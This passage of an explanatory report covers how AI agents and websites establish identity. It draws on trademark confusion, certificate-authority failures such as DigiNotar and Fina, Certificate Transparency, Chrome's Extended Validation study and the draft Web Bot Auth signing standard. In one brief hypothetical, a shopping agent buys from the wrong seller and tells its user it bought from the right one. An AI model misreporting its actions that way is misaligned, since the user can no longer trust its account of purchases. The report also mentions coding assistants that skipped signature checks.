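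One reply is that most users care about affiliation anyway. If an agent orders twenty kettles instead of two, Ms Okafor needs to know which company will put it right, and the model's name will not help her. The Cameo dispute was likewise about whose approval people thought they were getting. This argument is persuasive for shoppers and shops, but much less so for a researcher whose results depend on the model or a programmer who pays extra for a particular one.

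Timing is a more serious limitation. Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs, as when IYO got its order before anyone could buy an io device, but the name's owner must first notice the problem and be able to pay for a lawsuit. Sora's feature had used Cameo's name for 52 days before Lee's first order, and OpenAI's suit against Ravine took almost two years to reach a final ruling, whereas strangers took over Clawdbot's old accounts in seconds. An anonymous scammer can also ignore an injunction, although a court may still be able to issue orders to the registrar or platform that hosts the name.

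### When software does the choosing

None of the three rulings concerns a purchase by an AI agent, so we can only infer how the test would apply to one. Some factors would apply differently. For example, a program that compares names letter by letter would not confuse IO with IYO, even though they sound the same. But if Ms Okafor spoke her order aloud, the software would have to choose a spelling, and the similarity in sound would matter again.

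The care a buyer takes is harder to judge when the buyer is an AI agent. Courts imagine a reasonably prudent customer with limited time and patience. Depending on its model and instructions, an agent could check the trademark register and the seller's domain before every purchase, or it could take the first search result. A judge would have to decide whether to expect as much care as a sensible person would take or as much as software can. Surveys would also be weaker evidence. Researchers question hundreds of people because people differ, but running one agent 400 times is closer to asking one person 400 times, and the answers might change with the next update.

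Courts could still treat an agent's mistake as evidence that the names are confusing. The Ninth Circuit has accepted investors as a stand-in for consumers. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, it also regarded a shopping agent as the user's tool, though it was applying anti-hacking law. On that view, the agent's mistake would count as the user's. But if Ms Okafor's agent bought from Larkfeld and told her that it had bought from Larkfield, she would be wrong about the seller even though she never saw the name that caused the error.

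## Certificate authority failures, from DigiNotar to the 1.1.1.1 certificates

A certificate authority can decide within minutes that an applicant controls a web domain, and browsers accept that decision without confirmation from anyone else. Since 2011, several authorities have issued certificates to the wrong party, lost control of their keys or broken the industry's rules. Any organisation that vouches for AI agents could fail in the same ways.

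### Why the weakest authority matters most

Buying its certificate from even the most careful authority does little to protect Larkfield's customers, because browsers accept a certificate for larkfield.example from any authority on their list of trusted roots. An impostor needs only one of those authorities to make a mistake, possibly one Larkfield has never heard of.

Suppose a browser trusts 50 authorities, and each has a 1% chance of issuing a false certificate in a given year. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one authority fails that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, even though each authority looks quite safe by itself.

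Software that trusts a certificate authority will accept its certificates for any domain, however small the authority is. A tally by the blog Unmitigated Risk attributes 46.5% of unexpired certificates to the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service, while the Croatian authority Fina had about 201 certificates in total.

A domain owner can publish a record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Authorities must consult this record before issuing a certificate, but browsers do not check it, so it does not protect against an authority that skips its checks or has lost control of its systems.

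Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that an attacker with a false certificate also needs the matching private key, victims whose software trusts the issuer, and a way to intercept their traffic. Someone met all these conditions in Iran in August 2011.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes what the security company Fox-IT found when it investigated DigiNotar's collapse. An intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011, issued the first false certificate on 10 July, and eventually compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities.

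DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared issued certificates with the company's office records, and the two did not match. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, says that DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day and another 204 by 27 July. By the end of the month the company thought it had contained the problem and had not told the public.

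But DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains, including Gmail's. From 4 August, attackers used it on a large scale to pose as Google to people in Iran. On 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar's discovery, a Gmail user there posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome had caught the certificate because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites, but a browser that made only the standard checks would have accepted it.

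One of those standard checks was to query DigiNotar's server about whether the certificate was still good. The server returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of, as the technical standard then prescribed, and it had no record of this one. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to reject every serial number not on a list of known valid certificates.

Fox-IT later used the browsers' queries to estimate the number of victims. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled were relays that people in Iran could have been using. The usual figure of 300,000 affected users is rough, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not send queries. The attackers could probably read victims' email and use it to reset passwords for other services. DigiNotar's own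 server had been receiving these queries for more than three weeks before the forum post, so the company already had evidence of the attack.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some in the names of Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and several rival certificate authorities. It called the list incomplete because DigiNotar kept its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder had tampered with them. Browser makers therefore could not safely keep accepting DigiNotar's genuine certificates. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. Its customers had to replace their certificates, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some of the old ones into November, with extra precautions.

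### Delegated checks and broken rules

Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had left the same signature that investigators found after a March 2011 breach at another authority, Comodo. According to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*, the Comodo attacker compromised several of the company's resellers and obtained certificates for sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, Skype and Mozilla. Comodo had been relying on resellers to check that applicants controlled their domains, even though Eddy Nigg had obtained a certificate for www.mozilla.com in 2008 through a reseller that made no such check. After the 2011 attack, Comodo took the checks back from its resellers and stayed in business.

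Symantec broke the rules itself, with no intruder involved. SSLMate, which sells a service for spotting unauthorised certificates, reports that over several years Symantec issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without the domain owners' permission. After one for google.com was discovered in 2015, Google required Symantec to publish all its certificates in public logs. In 2017 SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, found over 100 more that Symantec had issued without proper checks. An investigation then uncovered further violations, and all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec.

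Chrome and Mozilla dropped another large authority, Entrust, over its compliance with security standards. Cloudflare reports that they announced they would not trust certificates Entrust issued after November 2024, and that Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from a competitor, SSL.com. A cut-off date lets existing certificates run until they expire, which gives customers time to move. This would have been too lenient for DigiNotar, because the problem was the certificates it had already issued.

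An authority can also follow the rules and still certify an impostor. Shortly before 6 October 2026, attackers hijacked the registries for web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). This let them change the records that authorities check to see who controls a domain. Authorities then issued 12 unauthorised certificates for Google and YouTube domains, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports 32 unauthorised certificates in total, which researchers found by searching public logs. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says there is no reason to think the authorities did anything wrong.

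### How Certificate Transparency works

Those logs are part of Certificate Transparency, a system engineers developed after the DigiNotar attack. It makes a false certificate hard to hide, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several public logs run by independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a commitment to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day. The authority attaches these timestamps to the finished certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.

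The log's operator must then be able to prove that it kept this commitment. It does this with hashes, which digital signatures also use. In a log with eight certificates, the software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs to get four numbers, then two, then a single top hash, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three numbers: the hash of certificate 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with the hash of certificate 3 and check that the result matches the top hash. For a log of a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 numbers.

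The same structure makes the log append-only. If the operator deleted or altered an old certificate, the top hash would no longer match the one already published. Adding new certificates also changes the top hash, so the operator provides a second short proof that the new log still contains everything in the old one. A dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people, but those people would find out if they compared top hashes.

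In the last step, domain owners look for certificates they never requested. The log's software accepts false certificates as readily as genuine ones, but Larkfield knows which certificates it ordered and can spot any others. Google caught Symantec's google.com certificate this way in 2015, using a program that monitors the logs.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. Someone who impersonated it could see which sites people look up and direct them to the wrong addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

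Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had entered the wrong address while testing their systems, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys were destroyed, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina's explanation is plausible, since the certificates named an organisation called "TEST D.D." and Fina revoked several of them within minutes. But it is a weak excuse, because authorities must not certify an address without checking who controls it. Fina's own incident report, Perincic's *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, adds a thirteenth certificate, for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address. Fina's written procedures had permitted test certificates since 2019, and its internal audits sampled only customers' certificates.

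All twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in the public logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. Cloudflare runs logs itself and alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. However, its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had so many certificates of its own, and filtered the results so little, that staff could not keep up with them. It had therefore not switched on alerts for all its domains.

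An outsider raised the alarm in a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare then misjudged two reports sent through its official channel for security problems, and began investigating on 3 September after a third appeared on a public mailing list. About nine hours after Cloudflare first notified it, Microsoft said it was blocking the certificates. Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning.

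Cloudflare calls the detection lucky, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to appear in a log and would have accepted these even if Fina had not logged them. Lists of trusted roots gave most users better protection. Microsoft's list included Fina, but the default lists of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not, so software using those lists would have rejected the certificates even if nobody had read the logs.

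### Why revocation is slow

An authority can revoke a certificate by adding its serial number to a published list, or by reporting it as revoked when a browser asks. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the industry's rules for web certificates, explains why neither method is reliable. One web page can load material from dozens of domains, each with its own certificate to check. The answers may arrive late or not at all, and browsers usually proceed without them, because otherwise a fault at an authority could make thousands of working sites unreachable. The queries also reveal to the authority which sites a person visits.

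Certificate authorities can be slow to revoke a certificate, since doing so can take a customer's site offline until the customer installs another. The rules require revocation within 24 hours in some cases and within five days in others. Microsoft's certificate authority acknowledged missing a five-day deadline, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*.

Browser makers have therefore built their own emergency channels, which they used in October 2026 against the Indian authority eMudhra. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated eight of its private keys in April 2025 with too little randomness, so anyone could forge certificates for any website. A researcher named Wayne proved this on 17 October 2026 by using each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne".

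*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that Chrome and Firefox blocked the affected certificates the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. The logs contained no certificates signed with these keys, so nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require certificates to be logged. Nobody knows whether attackers used them against the many other programs that do not require logging. Some of those programs also ignore revocation and needed separate updates. Those updates covered components for Python, Node.js and Go, which developers also use to build AI agents.

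Chrome then set a cut-off of 16 November for new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root. eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the global market for web certificates, but Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says the company had not given convincing answers about how it handled its keys.

### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate that expires soon does less damage if revocation fails, because software checks the expiry date without contacting anyone. The industry's first common rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum from 39 months to 825 days, and the maximum later fell to 398 days. In April 2025 the forum adopted further cuts, with 25 certificate authorities in favour, five abstaining and none against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted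 in favour. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* gives the schedule.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit now applies. By 2029 an authority will also have to recheck control of a domain after 10 days, instead of relying on a check that may be more than a year old. This matters because a domain's former owner may still hold a valid certificate and its key.

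The DigiNotar and Fina cases suggest how much the 47-day limit would help. Fina issued one of its certificates for 1.1.1.1 on 24 May 2025 and revoked it 103 days later. Under the new limit, it would have expired on 10 July, before anyone noticed it. DigiNotar's false Google certificate dated from 10 July 2011 and would have expired on 26 August, but that was only three days before its actual revocation and after three weeks of mass interception. Short lifetimes therefore help against forgotten or outdated certificates but do little against an attacker who acts at once. They also require websites to renew about eight times a year, which is impractical without automation.

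Quick replacement also helps when a type of key becomes unsafe. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Chrome plans to stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. The change is part of Google's preparation for quantum computers that could forge signatures.

### What this means for vouching for AI agents

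Despite these failures, web certificates work well. They let people connect securely to sites they have never visited, without judging any authority themselves. Software can check the basic claim, that an applicant controls a domain, because it is narrow, although some certificates also carry a verified company name. When an authority fails, much of the argument happens in public. Strangers questioned Fina on Mozilla's website for months, and its slow answers revealed that it had been issuing certificates without the automatic error checks that the rules call for.

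Anyone who sets up a similar system for AI agents must decide who may issue credentials, and for which agents. If shops accept any issuer's word about any agent, Larkfield again depends on the least careful issuer. Its customers would also depend on whoever actually does the checking, and at Comodo those were the resellers. Registries that list agents face the same choice.

It is less obvious who would watch the issuers. Certificate Transparency works because domain owners know which certificates they ordered and have a reason to object to any others. Larkfield could likewise spot a credential that falsely named it as an agent's operator. But if Larkfield's own agent ran on a cheaper model than the one listed in its credential, Larkfield might be the only one who knew, and it would have no reason to complain. The model's maker might notice, as Moonshot's employees did with Composer 2, but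 could easily miss it. Public logs would also be a poor place to record what Ms Okafor has allowed her agent to buy.

Someone must also be able to expel a bad issuer. On the web, this power belongs mainly to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, because few sites would buy certificates that trigger browser warnings. AI agents have no equivalent of the browser, since no one type of software handles nearly all their dealings. Google and Microsoft may also have a conflict of interest, because they run certificate authorities as well as judging them, and both supply AI agents.

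Finally, the system needs a way to make every program that relies on it quickly stop trusting a key. Browser makers took between a few hours and three days to block eMudhra's keys, and some other software still needed an update after that.

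## Chrome's experiment on whether people notice a verified company name

An ordinary web certificate can confirm that a customer has reached larkfield.example, but not which company runs the site. In 2007 certificate authorities introduced the more expensive Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which also confirms the company's name, and browsers displayed that name beside the web address. In January 2019 Google hid the name from a large sample of Chrome users to see whether they would behave differently, and found no difference on nearly every measure.

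### What Extended Validation promised

Before issuing an EV certificate, the authority's staff check that the company legally exists, confirm its business address and phone number, and verify that the person placing the order is authorized to act for it. This takes days or weeks, according to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). Bank of America's certificate, for example, records a Delaware corporation with its registry number and a Chicago location.

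An impostor could copy a bank's page exactly but was not supposed to be able to get an EV certificate in the bank's name. In theory, a customer would see that the bank's name was missing from beside the address and leave. To do so, the customer had to remember that the real site showed a name there, notice that this one did not, and treat the difference as a reason to stop.

The name itself could also mislead. Thompson and colleagues point out that the personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", which many of its users may not have recognised. Two companies in different states or countries can also register the same name. One researcher registered a "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company and got an EV certificate for it. Another got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Unlike the false certificates for Google, these were issued to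 the real companies they named. Certificate authorities can refuse such requests. According to the security researcher Troy Hunt, DigiCert declined to issue a certificate for the second Stripe because of "risk factors".

### Hiding the name from 1% of users

Thompson and colleagues at Google analysed two weeks of data from Chrome's stable channel, the version most people use. Chrome randomly assigned 1% of users to a group that saw only a padlock on sites with EV certificates, and another 1% to a control group that still saw the company name. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser. The sites were genuine, but to the first group they looked the same as perfect copies without EV certificates would.

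The researchers chose actions that might reveal distrust, such as leaving a page or declining to enter card details.

| What users did on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Went back or forward | 3.61% | 3.61% |
| Reloaded the page | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved card | 55.52% | 55.91% |
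| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened the Page Info panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

The card figures are shares of the times Chrome made the offer, and the others are shares of page visits. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. For forms, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, so any average effect was tiny. The evidence on downloads is weaker because their interval includes a fall of 1.05 points, more than a quarter of all downloads.

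Page Info is a panel that opens when a user clicks beside the address and shows details of the connection. People opened it far more often when the company name was there to click, but they rarely did anything once it was open. Per page visit, they looked at the certificate or changed a setting about as rarely with the name as without it. The researchers could not tell whether people were curious about the name or had clicked it by accident.

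The researchers also tested three measures for each of the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates. About three of these 60 tests should appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and six did. Only one, for visits to a single site, passed the stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests. Users who could not see the name visited that site 14.31 times on average, against 18.57 times in the control group. This 23% drop is not trivial for one business, but the researchers could not adjust it for how much each group browsed overall. Four other sites also had significantly fewer visits at the 5% threshold, so a real effect on some sites remains possible.

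The experiment measured what people did, not what they noticed. Some may have seen that the name was gone and carried on because they had reached their bank through a bookmark. Others may have reacted in ways Chrome did not record, such as typing a throwaway password. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test a fake site at an obviously wrong address, where a missing name might prompt someone to read the address and spot the fraud.

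### Surveys on names and addresses

To test situations they could not create in people's own browsers, the researchers showed screenshots of login pages to over 1,800 people in the US and UK. Americans saw PayPal and Britons saw the bank HSBC. In one survey, every version showed the right company name, but the country code beside it varied. It was correct, missing, or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil, as could happen if someone registered the same name abroad. Depending on the version, 56% to 68% of Americans and 44% to 56% of Britons said they would feel very comfortable logging in. The differences between versions were not statistically significant.

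When people explained their answers, no more than 8% in any group mentioned an odd country code, and some of those accepted it anyway. One wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Only about 1% gave the EV certificate as a reason for feeling comfortable. Far more mentioned the padlock, their familiarity with the site or the page's design.

A second survey tested a change in Apple's Safari browser, which used to show the company name instead of the address and had switched to showing the address in green. The change made no significant difference to how comfortable respondents felt. However, 13% of the Americans who explained their reaction to the old design were uneasy because they could not see the address.

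People weren't good at reading addresses either. In a third survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The end of the address, tinyurl.com, identifies the site's owner, who can put "google.com" in front of it. When asked which website this was, 85% said Google and 13% identified it from the address. Seven designs, most of them meant to draw attention to tinyurl.com, made no significant difference in how comfortable people felt. A design that displayed only "tinyurl.com" made more people mention doubts, but didn't make them measurably less willing to log in.

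Answering questions about a screenshot puts no money at risk, which could make people careless. But the questions also prompted them to think about security, which ordinary browsing does not. Thompson and colleagues think the prompting matters more and treat the results as an upper limit on how much the company name influences people.

The researchers recommend active warnings instead, such as a full-page alert when an address looks suspiciously like a popular one. Such warnings interrupt users, so they don't rely on users noticing that a badge is missing. Earlier redesigns of Chrome's connection warnings had persuaded more people to turn back.

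### Chrome's decision and the industry's reply

O'Brien (2019) announced on 8 August, in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, that Chrome 77 would move the company name into Page Info. Few people would see it there, since only 4.65% of users in the experiment's control group opened that panel during the study. Apple had already dropped the name from Safari's address bar, and Mozilla planned to do the same in Firefox. In an accompanying explanation, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledged that no single study proved the indicator completely ineffective or impossible to improve, and relied on the new study together with laboratory research from the 2000s.

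Certificate authorities, which sold EV certificates, objected. *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), a response from their trade group, the PKI Consortium, cites a survey that found no EV certificates on 3,494 phishing sites with encrypted connections. It also cites research from RWTH Aachen University that found EV certificates on 7% of honest sites with certificates but only 0.4% of phishing sites.

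In the Aachen figures, a company name was good evidence that a site was honest, but a missing name was poor evidence of fraud. Among 1,000 honest sites and 1,000 phishing sites, about 70 of the honest ones and 4 of the phishing ones would have EV certificates. Seeing a company name would therefore lower the chance of phishing from 50% to about 5%, while seeing no name would raise it only to 52%, because 930 honest sites would have no name either. A missing name was more informative on a site that normally displayed one, but only to a visitor who remembered that. Jonathan (2019), a contributor to a mailing list on browser security, noted that criminals imitated banks constantly even though most banks had EV certificates. PayPal's name had also been missing from Chrome on Windows since early 2018, and PayPal had not fixed it.

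The trade group compared the company name to a seat belt, which people notice at once when it is missing, and blamed browsers for changing the design so often that nobody could learn it. It proposed a common indicator and training for users. This might have worked better, and the Chrome study did not test it. But people notice a missing seat belt because nearly every car has one, whereas most honest websites never had an EV certificate. The group's argument that a verified name helps the police find a fraudster is stronger, because it holds even if no customer reads the name.

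EU law has since revived the idea. It requires browsers to recognise certificates from authorities approved under EU law and to display the identity data, according to the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024). *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) describes objections from browser makers and security researchers. Firefox has supported these certificates since version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026).

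### Newer studies of labels on AI

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people notice a badge that verifies an AI agent's operator, or whether they can tell unlabeled AI models apart. The closest experiments are about labels that identify something as AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and 97.8% of them remembered it. But 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they remembered one, so memory is an imperfect measure of noticing. The chatbot shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no meaningful difference. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the label also revealed the chatbot's instructions to persuade them,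 the shift fell to 6.3 points. People can therefore act on a label that gives them new information, at least when researchers put it in front of them. An unfamiliar operator's name would also be new information, but it might mean little to them.

A more explicit label doesn't always change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but they remained just as convinced they were right.

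People also tend to believe false labels. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), participants played against people, some of whom the researchers had labelled as AI. Only 9.2% later said they had doubted the labels. The researchers had excluded anyone who could not recall the labels, so this figure covers only people who had noticed them.

Without labels, the 786 people in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did no better than chance at identifying which members of their group chat were AI. Telling one model from another may be easier or harder. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents complaints from many regular ChatGPT users that it felt different after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but they knew about the change.

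A change in the model itself can be harder to notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the results of asking Anthropic's Sonnet 5 the same questions every day. On six days in September, its comments were about 16% longer and it gave a different date for the end of its training data. The paper suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name, and notes that an ordinary user could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.

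### A "verified agent" badge

Suppose Ms Okafor's shopping app shows a "verified" badge beside Larkfield's agent. The Chrome study suggests that she would probably not notice if an impostor's agent had no badge. She might also take "verified" to mean that the agent is safe, although the badge may confirm only which company runs it. Browsers showed the EV name outside the web page, where the site could not alter it, but a badge inside a chat window may be just a picture that anyone can copy.

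She may also keep trusting the badge after the checks behind it have lapsed. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students who were given AI-written study materials marked as verified trusted them because they knew the tutor who had checked them. The study warns that people can keep trusting such a label after the checking becomes careless or an update changes the model's output. It recommends recording who checked what, and when. For Larkfield's agent, such a record would also show whether anyone had checked the model or only the company.

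Software can instead make the check itself and interrupt the user only when the check fails. Chrome's extra check for Google's own sites, which exposed DigiNotar's false certificate in 2011, worked this way. But someone must first specify what the software should find. If most honest agents have no credential, a warning about every agent without one would appear constantly, and people would learn to dismiss it.

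AI agents can't be relied on to look for credentials by themselves either. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave AI coding assistants software projects to install, most of which came with added evidence of origin, such as signatures. The assistants opened any of this evidence before deciding whether to install in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. Most of the trials used a small model on a laptop-class computer, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 also never opened the evidence before installing in a further 122 trials. The task did not ask for a check, so the trials show only what the assistants did by default. Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant should do the check, so that it happens whether or not the model initiates it.

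## Signed web requests from agents, and agents that do not sign

A website can automatically check who runs an agent, but only if the agent sends something verifiable. Until recently, automated visitors mostly gave a name that anyone can copy or a network address that proves little. Engineers are now drafting a standard, Web Bot Auth, that lets agents sign their requests. Signing is voluntary, however, and a company that would rather not identify its agent can end up in court, as Perplexity did when Amazon sued it.

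### Names and network addresses

Each request from a browser includes a user-agent line, a short text that names the software. Automated programs can put their own names there, but any program can send another program's name instead.

The User-Agent line is unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post about the lawsuit, explains that many sites search the line for a familiar browser name and switch off features if they don't find it. New browsers therefore include the names of older ones. Chrome's line also mentions Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, and Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's line.

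Some operators also publish a list of the network addresses their agents use, so that a site can check a request's address against it. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the site sends its reply there. But Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and have little to connect them to the business renting them. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous use. Address lists don't help with an agent like Perplexity's Comet, which works inside the customer's own browser and so uses the customer's internet connection.

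An operator could instead agree on a separate password with every site its agents visit. That works for a few business partners, but not for an agent that might visit any shop on the web.

### How an agent signs a request

A document by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, dated 1 September 2026, is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its details may still change. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. A signature covering the whole request could easily break, because the computers that pass the request along may legitimately alter some parts, for example by reordering the end of a web address.

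Suppose Larkfield, the software company from the earlier examples, wants shops to recognise its agent. It generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed location on larkfield.example, which the standard reserves for this purpose. At 10:00 the agent asks a shop for its page on kettles. Before sending the request, the agent's software writes a short text containing:

- the shop's domain, the page it wants and the type of request (here, to read a page)
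- the address larkfield.example, where the shop can find the key
- the time now and an expiry time, say 10:05
- a short code calculated from the public key, so that the shop can pick the right one from the file
- a label showing that this is a Web Bot Auth signature

The software signs this text with Larkfield's private key. It then sends the request with three extra lines: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and Larkfield's address.

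The shop's software reads the address and, if it has no stored copy of Larkfield's keys, fetches the file. It picks out the key that matches the code, rebuilds the short text from the request it received, and uses the key to check the signature against that text. The software also checks that the time is before 10:05. For the agent's next request, it can use the stored key.

Meunier and Major want sites to distinguish three results: the signature is valid, it is invalid, or the site cannot tell, for instance because Larkfield's server is down. They advise against treating the last case as a pass or a failure. The site must also look for the key under the address in the request, not in a general collection of keys. Otherwise it could credit Larkfield with a request that somebody else signed, and Larkfield could not detect this because the site would never have contacted its server.

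The example covers more than the draft requires, which is only the shop's domain, Larkfield's address and the details of the key and times. A signature covering only those stays valid for any page on the site until it expires, so anyone who saw the request could reuse the signature there. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but the shop may use another company's server, called a proxy, to receive its traffic first, and that proxy would see the signature.

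The minimum signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually holds the contents of an order form, so someone could change "two kettles" to "twenty" in transit without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the agent can add a hash of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages, and a compulsory hash would force every agent to hold a complete body in memory before sending it. That is sensible for a search engine, but a shop that takes orders from agents should require the hash.

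Some operators already sign their requests. The draft still describes an older format for the line with the operator's address, because existing deployments send it. Programmers have implemented the method in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, and Cloudflare runs a demonstration server. But most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major expect sites to keep using address checks and their own lists of approved visitors alongside the new method.

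### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at larkfield.example signed the listed parts of the request. If the shop already knows that the domain belongs to Larkfield, this is much better evidence than a user-agent line. But, as with web certificates, whoever owns larkfield-orders.example can produce equally valid signatures. Shops can use signatures to recognise agents they trust, but an operator with a bad reputation can get around a ban by buying a new domain, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this.

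The signature does not show which model the agent used. Meunier and Major define an agent as the software that sends the request, and their examples are Chromium and curl, a program for transferring files. Larkfield could switch to a cheaper model and its signatures would look the same. A signature also does not show that the agent is well behaved, or that Ms Okafor agreed to what it is doing. The draft does not cover authorisation.

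The draft also allows several signatures on one request. In one example, Alice's agent uses a browser on another company's computer. The agent signs first, and then the browser signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site can tell that the browser passed on something the agent had signed, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice wanted.

Because the shop fetches Larkfield's key over HTTPS, it relies on the web certificate for larkfield.example. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol establishes authority over the domain only through that connection. If an attacker had a false certificate for the domain, like the one DigiNotar issued for Google, and could intercept the shop's connection, they could supply a different key and the shop would accept it as Larkfield's. The shop's server may also lack the protection that public certificate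 logs give browsers.

Keys can't be revoked either. If somebody steals Larkfield's private key, Larkfield can only remove the matching public key from its file and wait for shops to fetch a new copy. The sample file in the draft lets shops keep a copy for 24 hours, so the stolen key might work for a day after Larkfield removes the public key. Larkfield may also have difficulty discovering the theft, because requests signed with the stolen key go to the shops and not to Larkfield.

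### Gatekeeping and privacy

A reliable way to recognise agents also makes them easier to exclude. Two objections from the debate over Amazon's lawsuit show why this worries people, although neither was aimed at Web Bot Auth. Educated Guesswork argues that a browser should serve its user, and that a site that can dictate the user's software could ban ad blockers as easily as agents. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in the case with Mozilla and others, warned that site owners would use this power against competitors, such as price-comparison tools.

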